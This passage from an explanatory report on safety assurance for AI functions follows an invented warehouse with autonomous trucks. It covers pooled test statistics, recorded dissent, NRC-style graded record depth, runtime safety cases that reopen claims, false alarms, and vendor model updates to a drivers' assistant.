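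Pooling is the more serious mistake because more testing would hide it. If the trucks made another 260 approaches in full light without a miss, the total would be two misses in 1,260 and the bound would fall to just under 0.5%. The ten trucks would then be allowed into dim aisles because of tests done in full light.

The company has to show that the trucks meet the limit in dim light, and it can do so without proving that dim light is worse. The full-light trials could help only if there were good reason to think that light makes no difference, and with a hazed lens there is more reason to expect that it does. The difference between the two conditions may be chance, since both misses would fall among the 300 dim approaches about 9% of the time even if light made no difference, but that possibility is not enough to justify pooling the trials.

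Godbole and colleagues trained neural networks to estimate leaks in simulated reactor coolant pumps. They reported performance separately for the beginning, middle and end of life, and for leaks of up to 5 and up to 50 gallons a minute, so a reader can look up the results for the relevant conditions. The faulty entry does not allow this because it omits the number of approaches made in each lighting condition. An auditor who suspected a problem would have to go back to the recordings.

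### Who decides, and what happens to a disagreement

At the invented company, anybody may stop a truck, but only the safety engineer may return it to use after a degraded condition, because an unjustified return can kill someone, while an unnecessary stop wastes part of a shift. The engineer reports to someone who has no delivery targets. The engineer may not change the limit of 0.005, which sets how much harm the company tolerates. A director decides that after consulting a representative of the people who walk among the trucks.

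A test engineer disagrees with the decision about haze in full light. All 700 approaches took place around midday. Haze scatters bright light, so a low sun shining through the east loading doors could hide a person from a hazed camera. The record defines full light as at least 200 lux and sets no upper limit, so it permits driving straight into the sun.

Her dissent goes into the record next to the determination, with her name, the date, the specific claim she disputes and the result that would change her mind. The decision-maker has to answer in writing. In nuclear practice, an inspector who wants to change the status of equipment needs new technical evidence. That is a reasonable requirement for overturning a decision, but not for recording a dissent about a learned function, because people often suspect a weakness before anyone has tested for it. A dissenter only needs to name something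 the company could test or avoid.

The test would take 25 mornings, because it needs 598 approaches and the sun is low enough for about two hours each morning, which allows 24 approaches a day. The safety engineer instead has blinds fitted over the doors and adds "no direct sun" to the operating conditions. The new condition applies to all 50 trucks, since the original test plan did not include low sun either.

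If the two still disagreed, the director would decide, and the ten trucks would stay away from the doors in the meantime. The dissent stays in the record even after the company has dealt with it, because a later reader may need to know why the blinds are there before taking them down.

### How deep a record should go

If a company documented every piece of software in this much detail, its staff would soon stop reading the records. The NRC's graded approach to reviewing monitoring software, described earlier, can help match effort to risk. *On the Application of a Risk Informed Graded Approach for Advanced Condition Monitoring Programs*, a February 2026 report, explores this approach. It uses four factors: the equipment's importance, the software's task, the consequences of failure and the technology's maturity. According to Iyengar, the first factor has four classes.

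These classes come from a US nuclear regulation that classifies equipment by whether the plant's documents formally label it as safety-related and by whether it is in fact significant for safety. One class is for equipment that is significant but has no such label. The drivers' language-model assistant would be in the equivalent class at the warehouse if its supplier sold it as a convenience.

Using these factors to decide how detailed a function record should be goes beyond the NRC's purpose. The second factor also needs another level, because the truck's braking system acts on its own, while software that describes, diagnoses or predicts leaves the action to somebody else. The company therefore adds "acts" above "predicts".

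| Invented software | Consequence of failure | What it does | Technology | Depth of record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Death | Acts | Novel | Full record, staged tests, independent approval |
| Camera warning | Driver relies on braking that may not come | Diagnoses | Partly proven | Full record, including tests of drivers' responses |
| Drivers' assistant | Driver may move an unsafe truck | Advises | Novel | Criteria, tests after each update, human review of dangerous answers |
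| Planning of battery charging | A truck stands idle | Predicts | Proven | One line explaining why it needs no record |

When combining the factors, it is safer for the company to let the consequence set a minimum depth and allow the other factors only to increase it. If the company added up scores instead, a proven technology could offset a deadly consequence.

The depth can change over time. NRC inspectors consider operating experience and performance history, along with risk, when they choose operability determinations to review. The company could likewise ask for more evidence about a function that has missed demands, or whose monitor failed to detect a problem, as happened with the haze.

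Single entries vary in the same way. A cracked lamp cover may need one sentence and a signature, while haze needed 1,000 approaches because nobody could predict its effect on the model. The NRC expects to face similar questions about AI. Its *Public Meeting on Condition Monitoring* (2026) reports significant interest in using AI to analyse sensor data and find the causes of alarms, and states that the agency must be ready to assess such uses in a risk-informed way.

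### Safety cases that engineers update during operation

A record can be correct when someone signs it and wrong a month later. The same is true of safety cases, and researchers have worked on dynamic safety cases, which connect their claims to data from the running system.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) proposes a way to revise the confidence in a claim as operational data arrive. It also describes earlier approaches. In one, any breach of a safety performance indicator refutes the claim attached to it. In another, counts from operation gradually change the estimated probabilities, which engineers then use in a model of the whole system's risk.

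The invented truck's 1,670 staged approaches provide about as much evidence as 598 independent ones, because each group of ten shared a site. If all failure rates were equally likely beforehand, these approaches give a 95% probability that the truck meets its limit. Another 100 demands in the warehouse without a miss would raise the probability to 97%, while one miss among the 100 would lower it to 86%. After that miss, the company would be less sure under the gradual method and would have no valid claim under the strict one.

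The gradual calculation treats a miss in the warehouse as one more trial of the same kind, which is misleading if the miss has a cause that the tests left out. A truck that fails to detect someone in a new jacket may fail to detect everyone who wears that jacket, and 598 successes with other clothes would then be irrelevant. The company therefore reopens the record after a single missed demand. Once engineers know the cause, they can decide whether a revised probability is meaningful.

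#### A tool that reopens claims

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a scheme that covers design, operation and later changes. They write the safety argument as a diagram of linked claims and attach machine-readable notes to each claim. The scheme would work like this:

1. A claim carries a condition for a monitor to check and an identifier that links it to the monitor's log. It may also carry a minimum confidence, for example 0.95.
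2. If the condition fails or the confidence drops too low, the claim is open again, and the tool attaches the log or flags the missing evidence.
3. After a software update or a persistent alert, engineers sort the affected claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. For invalid and uncertain claims, they plan a new proof, a simulation or a manual review. They set priorities by the importance of the claim for safety and by a cost estimate made during design.
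5. When the new evidence is ready, they close the claim and increase its version number.

With a minimum of 0.95, the truck's claim would reopen after the single miss in the example above, because 86% is too low.

The researchers built only the design part of this scheme. Their software regenerates a safety argument when results change in PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in a mathematical model of a system. Engineers still have to link the results of a second verification tool by hand. The example is an imagined robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store, slowing down when radiation passes one threshold and halting when it passes a higher one. No robot ran with the monitors, so the work gives no evidence of how often claims would reopen needlessly or whether anyone would respond.

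The design part also has a limit for learned functions. Tools that examine every possible sequence of events in a model of the machine could check that the truck's control software always brakes when it receives a detection, but they cannot establish that the neural network will detect a person.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers templates that link claims to live measurements. It also proposes software for building the safety case, software for assurance bodies to check it, and a registry of approved versions. Its case study, a system that evaluates tenders for a government, is a useful test of whether the templates fit a real application, but it involves none of the physical danger of a warehouse truck.

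These tools address two problems reported in a survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite. People maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is costly and leads to errors, and estimates of what a change affects tend to be too pessimistic. Such estimates are safe in themselves, but they can force engineers to repeat so much work that they postpone the update.

#### False reopenings

Automatic reopening creates work as well. Three of the checks in the truck's record run separately on each of the 50 trucks. If each of these 150 checks had a 1% chance of a false breach each month, the fleet would average 150 × 0.01 = 1.5 false breaches a month. If every breach stopped the whole fleet, managers would soon look for a way around the tool. So a breach on one truck restricts only that truck at first, and the company extends the restriction if other trucks could share the cause. The software may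 impose restrictions, which only the safety engineer may lift.

The engineer will often suspect the monitor rather than the truck, and will sometimes be right. At the NRC's meeting, a Curtiss-Wright engineer said that bad or unreliable instruments cause most alarms from the firm's monitoring software. Nuclear plants still attribute an unexplained test result to the equipment until they can show otherwise. The company can likewise expect most breaches to be false and still require somebody to find the faulty instrument before closing the claim.

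### When a supplier changes the model without notice

Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. The application's owner then cannot freeze the configuration that the safety case describes, so the evidence in the function record may concern a model that is no longer in use.

The truck's own model is the easier case because its file is on the truck. If the supplier installs version 4.3 overnight, the file's fingerprint is different in the morning, and the record reopens before the truck moves. The company can restore version 4.2, which the evidence still covers, or keep the truck out of service until the new version passes its tests.

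The drivers' assistant runs on the supplier's computers, so the company has no file to check and has to rely on its daily test questions. Suppose the answers change on 20 May, and the supplier then admits that it replaced the model on 17 May. The company has to mark the old evidence as invalid from 17 May, even though the assistant passed the checks on the three mornings in between. It also has to review the answers drivers have received since that date, starting with those about brakes and collisions. If the supplier cannot give a date, the review has to go back to the last day the supplier confirmed the version.

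A contract can prevent much of this trouble. The company can ask for a fixed version, notice before any change, and enough time to test the new version before losing the old one. A small customer may not get these terms, but it can take the most dangerous tasks away from the model. When a driver reports that the camera lamp is on, simple software can display a warning that a person wrote, and a button on the truck can alert the supervisor to a collision. The company controls both, so a change to the supplier's model does not affect them.
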